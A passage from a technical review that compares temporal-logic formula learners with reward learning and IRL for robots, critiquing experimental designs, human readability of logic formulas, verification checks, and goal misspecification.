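Cho and colleagues compared their formula learner with inverse reinforcement learning (IRL). Their learner had an advantage because it had access to the task's reward, which the IRL methods had to learn. Most experiments that compare logic with rewards contain a similar advantage. In several of them, a person writes the formula instead of the program inferring it, so the experiment measures how much it helps to know part of the goal before seeing any demonstrations.

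### Fewer demonstrations without temporal logic

Researchers who use logic often point out how few demonstrations their programs need, but a reward learner can need similarly few if it searches over short, structured rewards. *GRACE* (Sapora, Hjelm and colleagues, 2025) infers a reward as a Python program. A language model looks at expert and random trajectories, then writes several programs that should give the expert's states higher values. The method keeps the best programs, and the language model revises them using examples of states they scored wrongly. In some tasks, an agent also trains on the best program so far, and its trajectories are added as negative examples.

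One test of GRACE used BabyAI, a set of simulated mazes with keys, balls and coloured doors. The main baseline was generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL), a 2016 method that learns from a classifier much as adversarial IRL does. GRACE had 8 expert trajectories per task and GAIL had 2,000. The table gives their success rates and those of an agent trained on the true reward.

| Task | GAIL | GRACE | True reward |
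|---|---|---|---|
| Go to the red ball | 0.35 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Open two doors | 0.37 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Open the matching door (a new task) | 0.20 | 0.35 | 0.79 |
| Many tasks with one shared reward | 0.31 | 0.92 | 0.95 |

GRACE's programs read an array that listed the type and colour of the object in each cell, while GAIL's reward model had to recognise the objects in images. GRACE's language model also contained a lot of information about doors and keys before it received any demonstrations. GRACE did worse on a simulated humanoid robot, where the state is a long list of numbers. With two language models, it scored 5,809 and 5,921, compared with 6,521 for GAIL and 6,512 for adversarial IRL, each with 200 trajectories.

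GRACE's rewards depend only on the current state, so these experiments do not test memory. They do show that a method without any temporal logic can use 250 times fewer demonstrations than the method it is compared with. Needing few demonstrations is therefore weak evidence for temporal logic formulas in particular, because any compact notation combined with prior knowledge of the task may produce the same reduction.

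### Formulas that people supply

Puranic, Deshmukh and Nikolaidis (2021), in *Learning from Demonstrations using Signal Temporal Logic*, used formulas to judge demonstrations. A user writes the task's requirements in signal temporal logic (STL), and the program infers a reward from the requirements and the demonstrations. For a robot crossing a grid, the requirements were to avoid obstacles at all times, reach the goal, and get there as fast as possible.

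The program weights each requirement by the total number of requirements minus the number it depends on. Reaching the goal depends on avoiding obstacles, and speed depends on both, so avoiding obstacles gets a weight of 3, reaching the goal 2 and speed 1. The program then exponentiates the weights and scales them to add up to 100%, which gives about 67%, 24% and 9%. A demonstration's score is the weighted sum of its robustness values.

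If a demonstration meets the requirements, the program puts rewards along its path, with larger ones towards the end. If it hits an obstacle, the program penalises only the states where that happened. The program then combines the rewards from all the demonstrations, giving better demonstrations more weight. The formulas also guide the robot's training. At each step, the program adds the robustness of the path so far to the reward, and ends the episode if the robot hits an obstacle.

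Puranic and colleagues compared this method with maximum causal entropy IRL on several small tasks, including FrozenLake (a grid with holes in the ice) and Mountain Car (a car must rock back and forth to get up a hill).

| Task | Demonstrations for IRL | Demonstrations with formulas |
|---|---|---|
| 5-by-5 grid | 70 | 3 |
| 7-by-7 grid | 150 | 5 |
| FrozenLake, 4-by-4 | 150 | 4 |
| FrozenLake, 8-by-8 | 800 | 5 |
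| Mountain Car | 10–20 | 2–3 |

The comparison favoured IRL in that its demonstrations were all optimal, while the other method could also use bad ones. But the formulas gave the other method most of the information that IRL had to infer. The 5-by-5 grid had one goal and two cells to avoid. If the start is fixed, there are 24 × 253 = 6,072 ways to place them, and the formulas identify the correct one before the first demonstration. For the speed requirement, the researchers also searched the map to find how long the shortest path would take. A control with the formulas and no demonstrations would show how much the three demonstrations contributed.

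The gap was smallest on Mountain Car, where the only formula required the car to eventually reach the flag, and both methods learned very similar rewards. This suggests that the advantage may grow when the formulas contain more information, but five tasks that differ in many other ways are not enough to show this.

IRL failed on a grid where the robot had to visit two goals. The STL method succeeded by learning a separate route for each leg, trying both orders and choosing the better one. This required a list of the goals. An IRL learner given the same list could also have treated the legs separately, so the result does not show that IRL would fail with the same information.

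People can also write the wrong formula. The 2021 paper prints the speed requirement as F(t ≤ T_goal), which means that the time is at or below the target at some point on the path. Every path satisfies this, because the clock starts at zero. The robot still found short routes, but the formula, read literally, does not favor them over long ones.

In a follow-up, Puranic, Deshmukh and Nikolaidis (2023), in *Signal Temporal Logic-Guided Apprenticeship Learning*, the researchers wrote the time limit with "always" instead, which has the intended meaning. They also let the robot improve on its demonstrations. The program infers a reward, trains a policy, keeps the best of the resulting trajectories and infers a new reward from them. It rates each trajectory by

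(sum of its robustness values) − λ × (sum of the differences between every pair of them)

where λ is between 0 and 1. For example, trajectories with robustness values of (3, 0, 1) and (2, 1, 1) both have a sum of 4. Their pairwise differences add up to 6 and 2, so with λ = 0.5 the ratings are 1 and 3. The program prefers the second trajectory because it does reasonably well on every requirement.

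With five demonstrations per task, a simulated robot arm reached target positions more than 99% of the time. It placed a cube correctly in 96 of 100 test trials and opened a door in all 100, even though only three of the five door demonstrations had succeeded.

The paper's table lists 16 to 100 demonstrations for rival methods on these tasks, mostly from other researchers' published results. The experiments had different designs, and the table makes the gap look larger than the text does. For the cube and the door, the table lists 16 demonstrations for the best IRL method, but the text says it used between 4 and 16. With four, one fewer than the paper's own method used, the IRL method was less stable on the door task.

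Counting demonstrations also leaves out the work of writing the formulas and the 10 million simulated steps the arm practised to learn the cube task. The researchers produced the demonstrations by training agents on detailed rewards that experts had designed, so a good reward already existed for these tasks.

When the target was on the table, the arm learned to push the cube there instead of picking it up. The formula required only that the cube end up in the right place, and Puranic and colleagues describe such behaviour as acceptable. A demonstrator who lifted the cube to avoid scratching the table would regard pushing it as a failure, but it still counts towards the success rate.

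### The same learner with and without a rule

The value of a formula is easier to measure when it is added to an IRL method and nothing else changes. Djeumou, Cubuktepe and colleagues did this in *Task-Guided Inverse Reinforcement Learning Under Partial Information* (2021) for a robot that sees less than its demonstrator. The learner uses maximum causal entropy IRL, and in one version the policy must also satisfy a given formula with at least a specified probability.

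The main test was a 14-cell maze with two trap cells. The robot slipped 10% of the time and could see only the walls around it, so six cells looked the same. Every version of the learner had features for time, reaching the exit and entering a trap. The added formula was G ¬bad, "never enter a trap", and the policy had to satisfy it at least 90% of the time.

A learner without the formula or any memory earned 57% less reward when the expert could see the whole maze than when the expert had the robot's limited view. With ten memory states, the drop was 18%. With the formula, the expert's better view made almost no difference, probably because a robot with a limited view cannot reproduce everything a better-informed expert does, and the formula specifies which part of the result the robot must preserve.

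This design avoids several of the earlier problems. The learner already had a feature for traps, so the formula introduced no new vocabulary. The researchers scored each policy by the true reward instead of by rule violations, and they gave their GAIL baseline an advantage by training it with a full view of the maze. However, the true reward penalised traps, so the formula gave the learner part of the correct answer. The experiment therefore shows that one correct rule can make up for missing information, but not that a program could have inferred the rule.

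### One formula learner against another

Afzal, Gambhir and colleagues (2023), in *LTL-Based Non-Markovian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, did infer the formulas. Their program searches for a formula in linear temporal logic (LTL) that is true of every good trace and false of every bad one. If several formulas fit, it gives a higher score to those in which every part helps explain the traces. For example, a robot that stays on brown tiles satisfies both "always brown" and "always brown or yellow". With the paper's settings, the first formula scores 2.5 times as high, because "yellow" contributes nothing.

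The researchers generated 1,000 good traces and 1,000 bad ones for each true formula on random 10-by-10 grids. They planned with the true formula and with each learned one, and compared how often the resulting policies satisfied the true formula. The average error was 0.031 for a version based on constraint solving, 0.037 for a faster greedy search, and 0.112 for Traces2LTL, a tool from 2018. The constraint-solving version and Traces2LTL were too slow for the full data, so each used only about 1,000 steps in total, or roughly ten traces.

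Despite the paper's title, the experiment includes no method that learns a numerical reward, so it cannot show whether formulas are better than rewards. It also suits formula learners because it supplies labelled failures, which sets of demonstrations usually lack. The demonstrator suits them too, since it was a random walker that an automaton kept from breaking the rule, which is close to the demonstrator that the KL score assumes.

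### How the designs tilt the results

| Experiment | True goal | Measure of success | Supplied in advance | Demonstrators | Task |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cho and colleagues, 2025 | Temporal logic formula | Rule violations and task reward | Task reward for the formula learner, extra features for IRL | Experts with no violations | Up to 22 state variables |
| Sapora and colleagues, 2025 | The simulators' own goals and rewards | Task success or reward | A language model's general knowledge | A bot in the mazes, people in a phone app | Mazes, simulated bodies and a phone's clock |
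| Afzal and colleagues, 2023 | LTL formula | Satisfaction of the formula | Labelled good and bad traces | Random walker that obeys an automaton | 10-by-10 grids |
| Puranic and colleagues, 2023 | The researchers' success conditions | Task success and number of demonstrations | Formulas for the whole task | Trained agents | Simulated robot arms |
| Puranic and colleagues, 2021 | Rewards for states | Number of demonstrations | Formulas for the whole task | One person and trained agents | Up to 2,500 states |
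| Djeumou and colleagues, 2021 | Weighted features | True reward | A correct rule, in one version | Planners | 14-cell maze in the main test |

When researchers write the true goal as a formula, a method that searches over formulas can in principle find it exactly, while a reward learner may be unable to express it. Three of Cho and colleagues' five baselines had no memory, so they could not have learned to visit three colours in order, however much data they had. IRL was at a similar disadvantage in the consent experiment, because the norm was an LTL formula and the reward had no features for actions.

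The choice of score can matter as much as the choice of goal. Suppose a policy breaks a rule on 1% of steps, independently at each step. Over 50 steps, it breaks the rule at least once in 39.5% of episodes. If each step without a violation earns 1 point and each violation earns 0, the same policy gets 99% of the maximum reward on average. Scoring by the share of episodes with a violation therefore favours methods that treat a rule as absolute, while average reward can make rare but serious failures look unimportant. Cho and colleagues reduced this problem by also reporting the task reward and the size of the violations.

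Experiments can also favor reward-based methods. Topper and colleagues used reward machines as the true goals and measured success by reward, and both choices suited their own method. In the 2021 experiment by Puranic and colleagues, the true goal on the 5-by-5 grid was a reward for each state, which should have suited IRL. The formula-based method still needed far fewer demonstrations, so the knowledge it received in advance seems to have mattered more than how the true goal was expressed.

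Many of the baselines were also old. Puranic and colleagues used a form of IRL from a 2010 thesis as a baseline, and Sapora and colleagues compared their 2025 method with techniques from 2016 and 2017. Cho and colleagues used newer baselines, from 2021 to 2023. None of these baselines infers a reward machine, though a method that does would be the most natural comparison for a formula learner on a task that depends on history.

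Computer-generated demonstrations also make a goal easier to recover than human ones do, because a planner that follows the true formula has no habits, such as putting the fork down before the spoon, and never switches goals partway through. The results therefore show how well a method works with an ideal demonstrator. Small tasks make recovery easier too. The altered lava grid, for instance, was a single map.

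### A fairer experiment

A fairer comparison would start with people who have goals of their own. For example, participants could show a robot how they want it to tidy a kitchen, then explain what they want in ordinary words. The researchers would withhold these explanations from both programs until the end. Nobody would write the true goal as a formula or a reward function, so neither method could benefit from a goal already expressed in the form it infers.

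Both programs would then learn from the same recordings and sensor data. If the formula learner has a proposition for "the plate is wet", the reward learner needs that feature too, and some form of memory. The researchers could test each program with and without a hint such as "never stack wet plates". The formula learner would treat the hint as a known clause, and the reward learner would treat it as a constraint, as in the maze experiment. Comparing the four versions would separate the effect of the hint from that of the notation.

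The robot should then work in kitchens that are new to both programs. Watanabe and colleagues call learned rewards fragile when the environment changes, and new kitchens would test that claim. Some kitchens should offer a shortcut that breaks a likely rule. In others, every option should break some rule, so the robot has to choose the least bad one.

Each participant would watch the robot without knowing which program had inferred the goal. They would say whether its behaviour was acceptable, a question suited to formulas, and which of two attempts they preferred, a question suited to rewards. Both programs should use equally good planners, because a participant could not tell whether the robot had the wrong goal or had a policy that did not follow the goal it had learned, as often happened in Cho and colleagues' peg task.

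If people accept 80% of one program's attempts and 90% of the other's, such a study would need about 200 independent judgements per program to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. Several judgements from the same person are not fully independent, so the actual number needed would be higher.

*Inference of Human-derived Specifications of Object Placement via Demonstration* (2025) already includes part of this design. It uses a spatial formal language, which describes the relative positions of objects, instead of a temporal one. Participants saw example arrangements based on a hidden specification. They then made their own arrangements and tried to state the rules, both in the formal language and in ordinary words. The program inferred a specification from each person's arrangements, and participants rated how well it matched the patterns in those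 arrangements.

The inferred specifications included the hidden rules 74% to 100% of the time, depending on the rule. Specifications that people wrote themselves got significantly fewer rules right. This is a problem for methods that rely on users' formulas, since Puranic and colleagues' 2023 analysis assumes that those formulas describe the task accurately.

The study compared inferred specifications with written ones, not with learned rewards, and the ratings concerned arrangements that participants had already made. The same participants could instead judge new arrangements from a formula learner and a reward learner, both given the same vocabulary and hints. If the two did equally well, the earlier advantage of formulas probably came from what people had told the programs in advance.

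## Can people read and check what was inferred?

Researchers who infer temporal logic formulas often call the results interpretable and give this as a reason to prefer them to learned rewards. "Interpretable" can mean that a person can read the result (put it accurately into ordinary words), predict from it what a robot will do, or correct it when it is wrong.

Having one of these abilities does not guarantee the others. In the simplified lava problem, maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) produced a penalty of 1.8 per red tile, while the fitted rule was H ¬red, "no lava so far". Both are easy to read. But predicting from the reward whether a robot will cross lava on a new map also requires knowing the discount factor, the value of recharging and the length of each route, while predicting from the rule mostly requires knowing whether a safe route exists. An engineer who wants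 the robot to avoid water too can change the rule to H ¬(red ∨ blue), but changing the reward requires choosing the size of a new penalty.

This comparison is kind to formulas, because the rule contains one proposition and one temporal operator. Many inferred formulas are longer.

### Explicit norms and accountability

The 2017 critique of IRL by Arnold and colleagues is about accountability as well as memory. They argue that people judge an agent by its intentions, its reasons, the norms it follows and what it would have done in other circumstances. A robot asked what it is doing in a queue could describe the behaviour it has learned, give a reason (it wants a ticket) or state the norm (this is how queues work). In their view, a robot that only tracks other people's preferences has no separate record of its norms to consult, or to change after a mistake. They want people to be able to correct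 a robot while it is acting, before one mistake leads to another, so they propose that robots store norms explicitly. This would also help a robot justify its actions when someone blames it.

An inferred formula provides only part of this. G ¬red states a norm but gives no reason for it. A robot can work out what it would have done in other circumstances by planning again under different assumptions, using either a formula or a reward. A robot with the lava penalty could report that it rejected a shorter route because two red tiles would have incurred a penalty of 3.6. The complaint that rewards are opaque applies better to a neural network than to a short list of weights.

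A stated norm accurately describes a robot's behaviour only if it governs that behaviour. In the peg-insertion experiment by Cho and colleagues, the policy often seems to have broken the learned formula, so quoting the formula would have misdescribed what the robot did.

### Making a reward legible

*Explaining Reward Functions to Humans for Better Human-Robot Collaboration* (Sanneman and Shah, 2021) sorts explanations of rewards into two groups. Some describe the features, by listing all the weights, listing only the most important ones, or merging features into broader concepts. Others show behaviour, such as the robot's best and worst trajectories, or its choices in states where a wrong action would have the worst consequences. Sanneman and Shah expected descriptions of features to work better in simple tasks and examples of behaviour to work better in complex ones. They also warn that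 people who understand every weight may still be unable to work out the best plan.

Tom Bewley and Freddy Lecue have proposed that rewards can also be written as a decision tree. Each branch tests a condition, such as whether the robot is wet, and each leaf gives a reward. A tree can show directly that recharging is good when the robot is dry and bad when it is wet, while a weighted sum needs an extra feature to express this.

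A reward weight can mislead even when it is easy to read. *Robots That Know What to Ask* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026) describes a person teaching a robot to carry a coffee cup past a laptop. The person concentrates on keeping the cup upright, so the distance from the laptop varies between demonstrations. An IRL learner then gives that distance a low weight, and the weight alone doesn't show whether the person didn't care about the laptop or just failed to attend to it.

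Merker and colleagues model the probability of a trajectory τ as proportional to

exp(Σᵢ βᵢθᵢφᵢ(τ))

where φᵢ is a feature, θᵢ is its true weight and βᵢ measures how consistently the demonstrations reflect that feature. If βᵢ is near zero, every value of θᵢ fits the demonstrations about equally well. Their program looks for such features by comparing how much each one varies across the demonstrations with how much it varies in simulations, both when a policy optimises it and when a policy ignores it. The robot then says, for example, that it is uncertain how to handle the distance to the laptop, and asks for new demonstrations with that in mind.

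In a study with a real robot arm, people gave more informative corrections after this kind of explanation than after no guidance or only watching the robot. They corrected the reward without editing any weights. However, the robot can ask only about features on its list, so it could not have asked about a laptop that it had no feature for.

### How well people read temporal logic

*Little Tricky Logic* (Greenman, Saarinen and colleagues, 2022) reports a more direct test of how people handle formulas. Students and researchers translated short formulas in linear temporal logic (LTL) into English, and English sentences into formulas. The study began after a roboticist made a mistake while introducing LTL at a colloquium and no one in the audience noticed. A later survey, *Misconceptions in Finite-Trace and Infinite-Trace Linear Temporal Logic* (Greenman, Prasad and colleagues), included 24 respondents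 from a symposium of specialists and their research groups.

These tasks test reading and writing, while two studies at MIT's Lincoln Laboratory tested whether people could predict outcomes from formulas in signal temporal logic (STL). In *STL: Surprisingly Tricky Logic* (Siu, Leahy and Mann, 2023), 62 people judged whether a formula guaranteed that a robot would win a grid version of capture the flag. They could answer that every plan the formula allowed would win, that some allowed plan could lose, or that no plan could satisfy the formula. In the follow-up, *STL: Still Tricky Logic* (Hurley, Paleja and colleagues, 2024), 55 people did a similar task with two possible answers.

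| Task | Participants | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| Say whether a trace satisfies a formula | Symposium group | 92% |
| Translate a formula into English | 57 students | 77% |
| | 29 researchers | 85% |
| | Symposium group | 80% |
| Write a formula for an English sentence | 57 students | 53% |
| | 29 researchers | 72% |
| | Symposium group | 66% |
| Judge whether every allowed plan wins (three answers) | 62 people, mostly not specialists | 45% |
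| Judge whether every allowed plan wins (two answers) | 55 people, mostly not specialists | 65% |

The formulas and participants differ between rows, but people did best when they had only one trace to consider. To approve a formula, a person has to consider every trace it allows, including ones nobody would think to produce.

The 45% score is lower than the roughly 50% someone would have got by always answering that the formula guaranteed a win, since half of the formulas in the pool did. Participants leaned towards approval, and when a formula allowed the robot to lose, they were wrong more often than right. This bias is especially harmful when checking a robot's goal, because it leads people to approve goals that allow failure. Siu and colleagues found the same bias when they reanalysed the earlier data on matching traces to LTL formulas.

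Each participant saw some formulas in symbols, some in English and some as decision trees. The format made no significant difference to accuracy, so unfamiliar symbols do not explain the result. This is also a reason to test reward trees before calling them readable. The 13 participants who knew formal methods well were about as confident when they were wrong as when they were right. Siu and colleagues also reviewed 25 papers that claimed temporal logic was interpretable, and none had tested the claim on anyone other than the authors.

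Hurley and colleagues tried to improve performance by having people construct examples. Participants in two groups had to draw three winning trajectories that satisfied a formula before approving it, or one losing trajectory that satisfied it before rejecting it. In one group, a program checked each trajectory against the formula. Both groups took about twice as long as a control group. Their accuracy was 66% and 67%, compared with 62% for the control group, and the differences were not significant. Three winning examples cannot rule out a losing one, and focusing on examples that work may distract people from looking for ones that don't.

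The writing scores matter because an engineer who notices an error in a formula has to write a better one, and even researchers gave wrong answers on the writing task 28% to 34% of the time. Many mistakes came from leaving out "always", so that a requirement applied only at the first step. When reading, people often forgot that "a until b" requires b to happen eventually. *Eventually, Understanding* (Prasad, Greenman and colleagues, 2026) presents an LTL tutor based on such misconceptions. One of its questions covers the fact that a does not have to stop when b begins.

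Sanneman and Shah designed a study that could have produced comparable figures for rewards, but their 2021 paper proposes the experiment without reporting results. People would describe how the robot makes decisions, pick out and weight the relevant features, choose the better of several trajectories, and demonstrate the best behaviour. The score for the last test is

1 − (R(ξ*) − R(ξᴴ)) / R(ξ*)

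where ξ* is the best trajectory and ξᴴ is the person's. If the best trajectory earns 10 and the person's earns 8, the score is 0.8.

Researchers could also show people a formula and ask them to choose or demonstrate a trajectory. The poor results for formulas undercut the claim that formulas are easy to check. They do not show that rewards are easier to check, because no published study appears to have tested people on both a formula and a reward for the same task.

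### A formula that seems to run backwards

One of the formulas that Cho and colleagues' program learned shows how hard it can be to spot an error. In the second navigation task, the robot had to visit red, then green, then blue. Without the distance thresholds, the true rule and the learned formula are:

True: F(red ∧ F(green ∧ F blue))

Learned: ((F blue) U green) U red

The learned formula reads from left to right as "eventually blue until green, until red", which sounds like the true order reversed, but its actual meaning differs from both orders. *Reinforcement Learning With Temporal Logic Rewards* (Li, Vasile and Belta, 2016) introduced the version of temporal logic that Cho and colleagues use. In it, "a until b" holds if b is true at some step and a is true at every earlier step. If b is true at the first step, there are no earlier steps, so a never has to be true.

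| Trace | True rule | Learned formula |
|---|---|---|
| Red, then no other colour | Violated | Satisfied |
| Blue, green, red | Violated | Satisfied |
| No colour, red, green, blue | Satisfied | Satisfied |
| Blue, no colour, green, red | Violated | Violated |

A robot that starts in red satisfies the learned formula immediately and never has to visit green or blue. In the second trace, red comes at step 3, so "(F blue) U green" must hold at steps 1 and 2. It holds at step 1 because the robot is in blue and reaches green next, and at step 2 because the robot is already in green. The trace therefore satisfies the formula, even though the robot visits the colours in exactly the wrong order. In the last trace, the extra step between blue and green breaks the formula, because at step 2 the robot has not yet reached green and never visits blue again.

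The printed formula has no brackets around "eventually blue", and the reading above follows the usual convention that "eventually" applies before "until". If "eventually" applied to all of "blue until green" instead, the first two traces would still satisfy the formula.

The definition in the 2016 paper also differs slightly from the standard one, because it judges the left side of "until" only on the part of the trace before the right side comes true. This does not change the result for the first two traces either, but it would make the formula wrongly reject the third. Cho and colleagues' search discards any formula that a demonstration violates, so they presumably used the standard definition.

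Under that definition, every trace that obeys the true rule also satisfies the learned formula, apart from small differences in the thresholds. A robot that visits the colours in the right order will, at every step before it first reaches red, still go on to reach green and then blue. More correct demonstrations would therefore not have exposed the error. When the researchers examined trajectories that satisfied the learned formula, 18.5% violated the true rule. They still describe the learned formulas as similar to the true ones, and the thresholds are close. For red, the learned distance is 0.061 and the true one is 0.06.

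The formula for the first navigation task has the same kind of gap. The true rule is to always avoid red, and to avoid blue until reaching green. In the learned formula, both requirements are on the left side of "until green", so a robot that starts in green may enter red.

Even specialists can overlook that "until" is satisfied immediately if its second condition holds at the start. Any trace in which the red light is off at the start satisfies (G red) U ¬red, but Greenman and colleagues, who give this formula as a common wrong answer, call it unsatisfiable.

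### What a program can check

A program can find such gaps more reliably than a person, because precise rules determine which traces satisfy a formula. To check whether one formula implies another, it searches for a trace that satisfies the first and violates the second. Suppose an engineer asks whether the learned navigation formula implies F green, "the robot visits green at some point". The program combines the learned formula with the negation, G ¬green, translates the result into an automaton and looks for a run that the automaton accepts. It finds a trace that starts in red and never visits green. The engineer can ask this question knowing only one thing that the true rule should guarantee.

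A program can also test whether any trace satisfies a formula. This satisfiability check would have caught the unsatisfiable formula that Kasenberg and Scheutz got in 18 of 20 runs. For the red light, it would produce a trace in which the light is off at the start. If the engineer then required the light to start on, the program would report that no trace satisfies the formula.

A vacuity check tests whether any part of a formula has no effect on whether the formula holds. The program replaces a part with something stricter, such as "false", and tests whether the formula still holds. If the robot starts in red, "false until red" is true, so the part about blue and green, which "false" replaced, has no effect on that run. If this happened on every run the robot could produce, the program would warn that the formula was true for a trivial reason.

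A model checker examines every run that a model of the environment allows, and either confirms that all of them satisfy the formula or returns one that does not. For the recharge task on the 8-by-8 grid, it would search the 256 pairs of tile and automaton state for a way to reach "failed". If the model includes wind, a probabilistic model checker computes how likely the robot is to reach that state. A runtime monitor checks only one trace at a time, but it needs no model of the environment. Hurley and colleagues used a monitor to check participants' trajectories, and it rejected 108 of 506.

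Some of these checks have counterparts for rewards. A program can plan with a learned reward and then model-check the resulting policy, but someone has to supply the formula to check against, and the result holds only for the modeled environment. An implication between formulas holds on every map, while proving something similar about a reward takes extra assumptions, such as the fixed discount factor and lack of wind in the earlier calculation of a safe lava penalty. The satisfiability check has no counterpart, since no reward rules out every plan. A program can check a reward machine's transitions like those of any automaton, but whether the robot takes a forbidden transition still depends on the reward values.

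The examples these checks produce can also help people, because judging whether a robot may start in red and then stop is much easier than judging the whole formula. *Temporal Logic Formalisation of ISO 34502 Critical Scenarios* (2024), which translates dangerous driving situations into STL, describes a tool that generates examples of a formula so that its author can see where it differs from what they meant. The researchers found the tool useful, although they already had a background in logic. Hurley and colleagues suggest showing people trajectories that only just satisfy a formula, since these may be the cases where the formula and the intention differ.

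These checks depend on the information the program receives. A check on formulas alone may return an impossible trace, such as one in which a tile is both red and green, unless someone specifies that each tile has only one colour. Model checking excludes impossible traces but inherits any mistakes in the model. Suppose a route runs for ten steps just above lava, and the wind pushes the robot down with probability 1/32 at each step. If the model omits the wind, the route will pass the check as safe, but on the real grid the robot would end up in the lava about 27% of the time. Incorrect labels, such as a shadow that the sensor reports as a brown tile, are harder to detect, because the formula, the model and the monitor all rely on them.

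## Does logical structure reduce misspecification or only expose it?

The checks just described find errors in a formula after a program has inferred it. Some researchers who prefer formulas also claim that a program is less likely to infer a wrong goal if it looks for a formula. These claims need separate evidence. The reduction thesis is that logical structure makes a wrong goal less likely or less harmful. The exposure thesis is that structure leaves wrong goals about as likely and as harmful but makes errors easier to find.

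Let e be the probability that a learner infers a wrong goal, and d the probability that a reviewer notices the error. The robot then acts on a wrong goal with probability e(1 − d). Suppose a formula learner and a reward learner are each wrong 20% of the time, and reviewers catch 40% of the wrong formulas but only 10% of the wrong rewards. Robots then act on a wrong goal in 12% of cases with formulas and 18% with rewards. Without review, both figures would be 20%. Lowering e would reduce them even without review.

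Logical structure can also hide an error by making a wrong goal look right, or move the error elsewhere, such as from the formula to the program that labels the states. The effect depends on whether the error comes from the form of the goal, the vocabulary, the model of the demonstrator or the data.

### A smaller set of possible goals

The best argument that logical structure reduces misspecification is that it can limit the learner to a few candidate goals, which leaves fewer chances for one to fit by accident. Suppose five demonstrations are unrelated to any of the candidate rules, and each demonstration has a 0.05 probability of satisfying a given rule by chance. A given rule then fits all five with probability 0.05⁵, or about three in ten million. The expected number of accidental fits is about 0.0003 among the 930 candidates that Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues used, compared with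 about 300 among a billion candidates.

Machine-learning researchers call such a restriction an inductive bias. It reduces overfitting if the true goal is among the candidates. Otherwise, the learner can only choose between wrong answers, and more data can make it more confident in one of them, as happened when the vocabulary lacked "brown". The grammar behind the 930 formulas cannot express visiting three colours in a given order, so a learner shown demonstrations of that task would infer a different one.

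Chou and colleagues prove that their program returns the shortest formula consistent with the demonstrations, if one exists, and they explicitly assume that the true formula, regions and cost function all lie within its search space. Even if this assumption holds, the shortest consistent formula may leave out part of the task, as did the one their program learned from a single coffee map.

Reward learners can restrict their candidates too, by using a few features or, as Sapora and colleagues did, short programs. Temporal logic differs in which goals it can express briefly. "Never" and "before" take only a few symbols, and a ban has no penalty that could turn out too small on the next map. This reduces error for tasks made up of orderings and prohibitions. For a goal that involves a trade-off, it only moves the error. Someone who would accept a little more risk for a much shorter trip has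 no exact minimum distance from lava in mind, so a formula that contains one is wrong about the threshold, whereas a reward could be wrong about the weight.

### Concepts without a common feature

A formula does not supply a missing term, and it can make an unreliable one look reliable. Arnold and Scheutz, two of the critics from 2017, returned to this problem in *Understanding the spirit of a norm* (2023), where they consider the norm of paying for an item before leaving a shop. Customers may pay at a counter, a desk or a self-checkout machine, and a clerk may ask them to pay at a till outside. They suggest that such norms resemble cluster concepts, whose instances have overlapping features but no single feature that all of them share.

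The norm is easy to write as G(outside → paid). The formula is short because it doesn't define "paid", which is the difficult part. A learner could infer this formula and still depend on a person or a neural network to decide what counts as paying. If the network recognises only indoor tills, the robot will treat a customer who paid outside as a thief. Reading the formula will not reveal this mistake, because the formula itself is correct.

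### Goals and irrationality

To infer a goal from behaviour, a learner must assume something about how people turn goals into actions. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) examine what happens without such an assumption. They describe a person as a pair (p, R), where R is a reward function and p is a planner, a rule that turns any reward function into a policy. The planner contains all the person's skill, biases and mistakes. An observer sees only the resulting policy, π = p(R).

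An observer who knows a person's policy π perfectly can predict every action, but any reward function R is still possible, because some planner ignores R and always produces π. Watching the person in more environments may not remove this ambiguity, although it can resolve the ambiguity from reward shaping.

Since few people would believe in a planner that ignores its reward, a preference for simple explanations might seem to solve the problem. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces a description. Three strange explanations turn out to be among the simplest:

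| Planner | Reward | What the person is like |
|---|---|---|
| Always follows π, whatever the reward | 0 everywhere | Wants nothing |
| Takes the action with the highest immediate reward | 1 for each action in π, 0 for others | Wants to do exactly what they do |
| Takes the action with the lowest immediate reward | −1 for each action in π, 0 for others | Hates everything they do and always does it |

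Any program that produces a compatible pair (p, R) can also produce π by applying p to R. A few more lines of code turn π into any of the pairs in the table, so none of them can be much more complex than the simplest compatible pair.

A believable account of a person needs far more detail. Armstrong and Mindermann's example is anchoring, in which an irrelevant number affects how much people will pay for something. A full account would have to specify how strong the effect is and why it seems stronger for chocolate than for wine. They argue this part of their case informally and present it as a conjecture. Their formal results also depend on the programming language, since someone could design a language in which the true explanation is the shortest. They therefore consider only languages that can express basic operations, such as negation, in a few symbols.

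One result does not depend on any conjecture about human complexity. For any planner p, let −p be the planner that, given a reward function R, does what p would do given −R. Then (p, R) and (−p, −R) produce the same behaviour and are about equally complex. For example, a competent person who wants to avoid lava behaves exactly like a perfectly incompetent person who wants to touch it.

Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that a learner needs "normative assumptions" about which goals are likely and what counts as roughly rational behaviour. These assumptions cannot come from observation alone. They argue that people must already share some of them, because people often agree about when someone else is acting irrationally.

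### A rule and its negation

All of this applies equally to goals written as logical formulas. A planner can ignore a formula as easily as a reward, so any formula is compatible with any behaviour. The ambiguity between a goal and its opposite also appears in the mathematics of Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues.

In the simplified lava problem, the rule H ¬red scored 0.37 per demonstration. The opposite rule is P red, "touch lava at some point". The demonstrator satisfied it once in ten runs, and its chance rate is 0.5, so it scores

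0.1 ln(0.1/0.5) + 0.9 ln(0.9/0.5) ≈ 0.37

The likelihood shows why. Apart from the dynamics weight, it is proportional to exp(λφ(ξ)). Replacing the rule with its negation, 1 − φ, and changing the sign of λ gives

exp(−λ(1 − φ(ξ))) = exp(−λ) · exp(λφ(ξ))

The factor exp(−λ) is the same for every trace, so it cancels when the probabilities are normalized. Someone trying to obey a rule therefore behaves just like someone trying to fail at the opposite rule. This is the logical version of the pair (−p, −R). A preference for short formulas would make things worse here, because P red has two symbols and H ¬red has three.

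The tie is broken by assuming that the demonstrator does at least as well as chance, which is a normative assumption in Armstrong and Mindermann's sense. This assumption is usually safe, but it fails when the demonstrator keeps making the same mistake. If an operator with a faulty map steers the robot into lava in nine of ten runs while trying to avoid it, the program will infer P red, and a reward learner with the same data will put a positive weight on red tiles.

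Anyone who knows what red means will see that both answers are absurd, so the formula is no better at exposing the error. If the tile were brown, a reviewer who did not know the task could not tell whether P brown was a mistake.

### A slightly wrong model of the demonstrator

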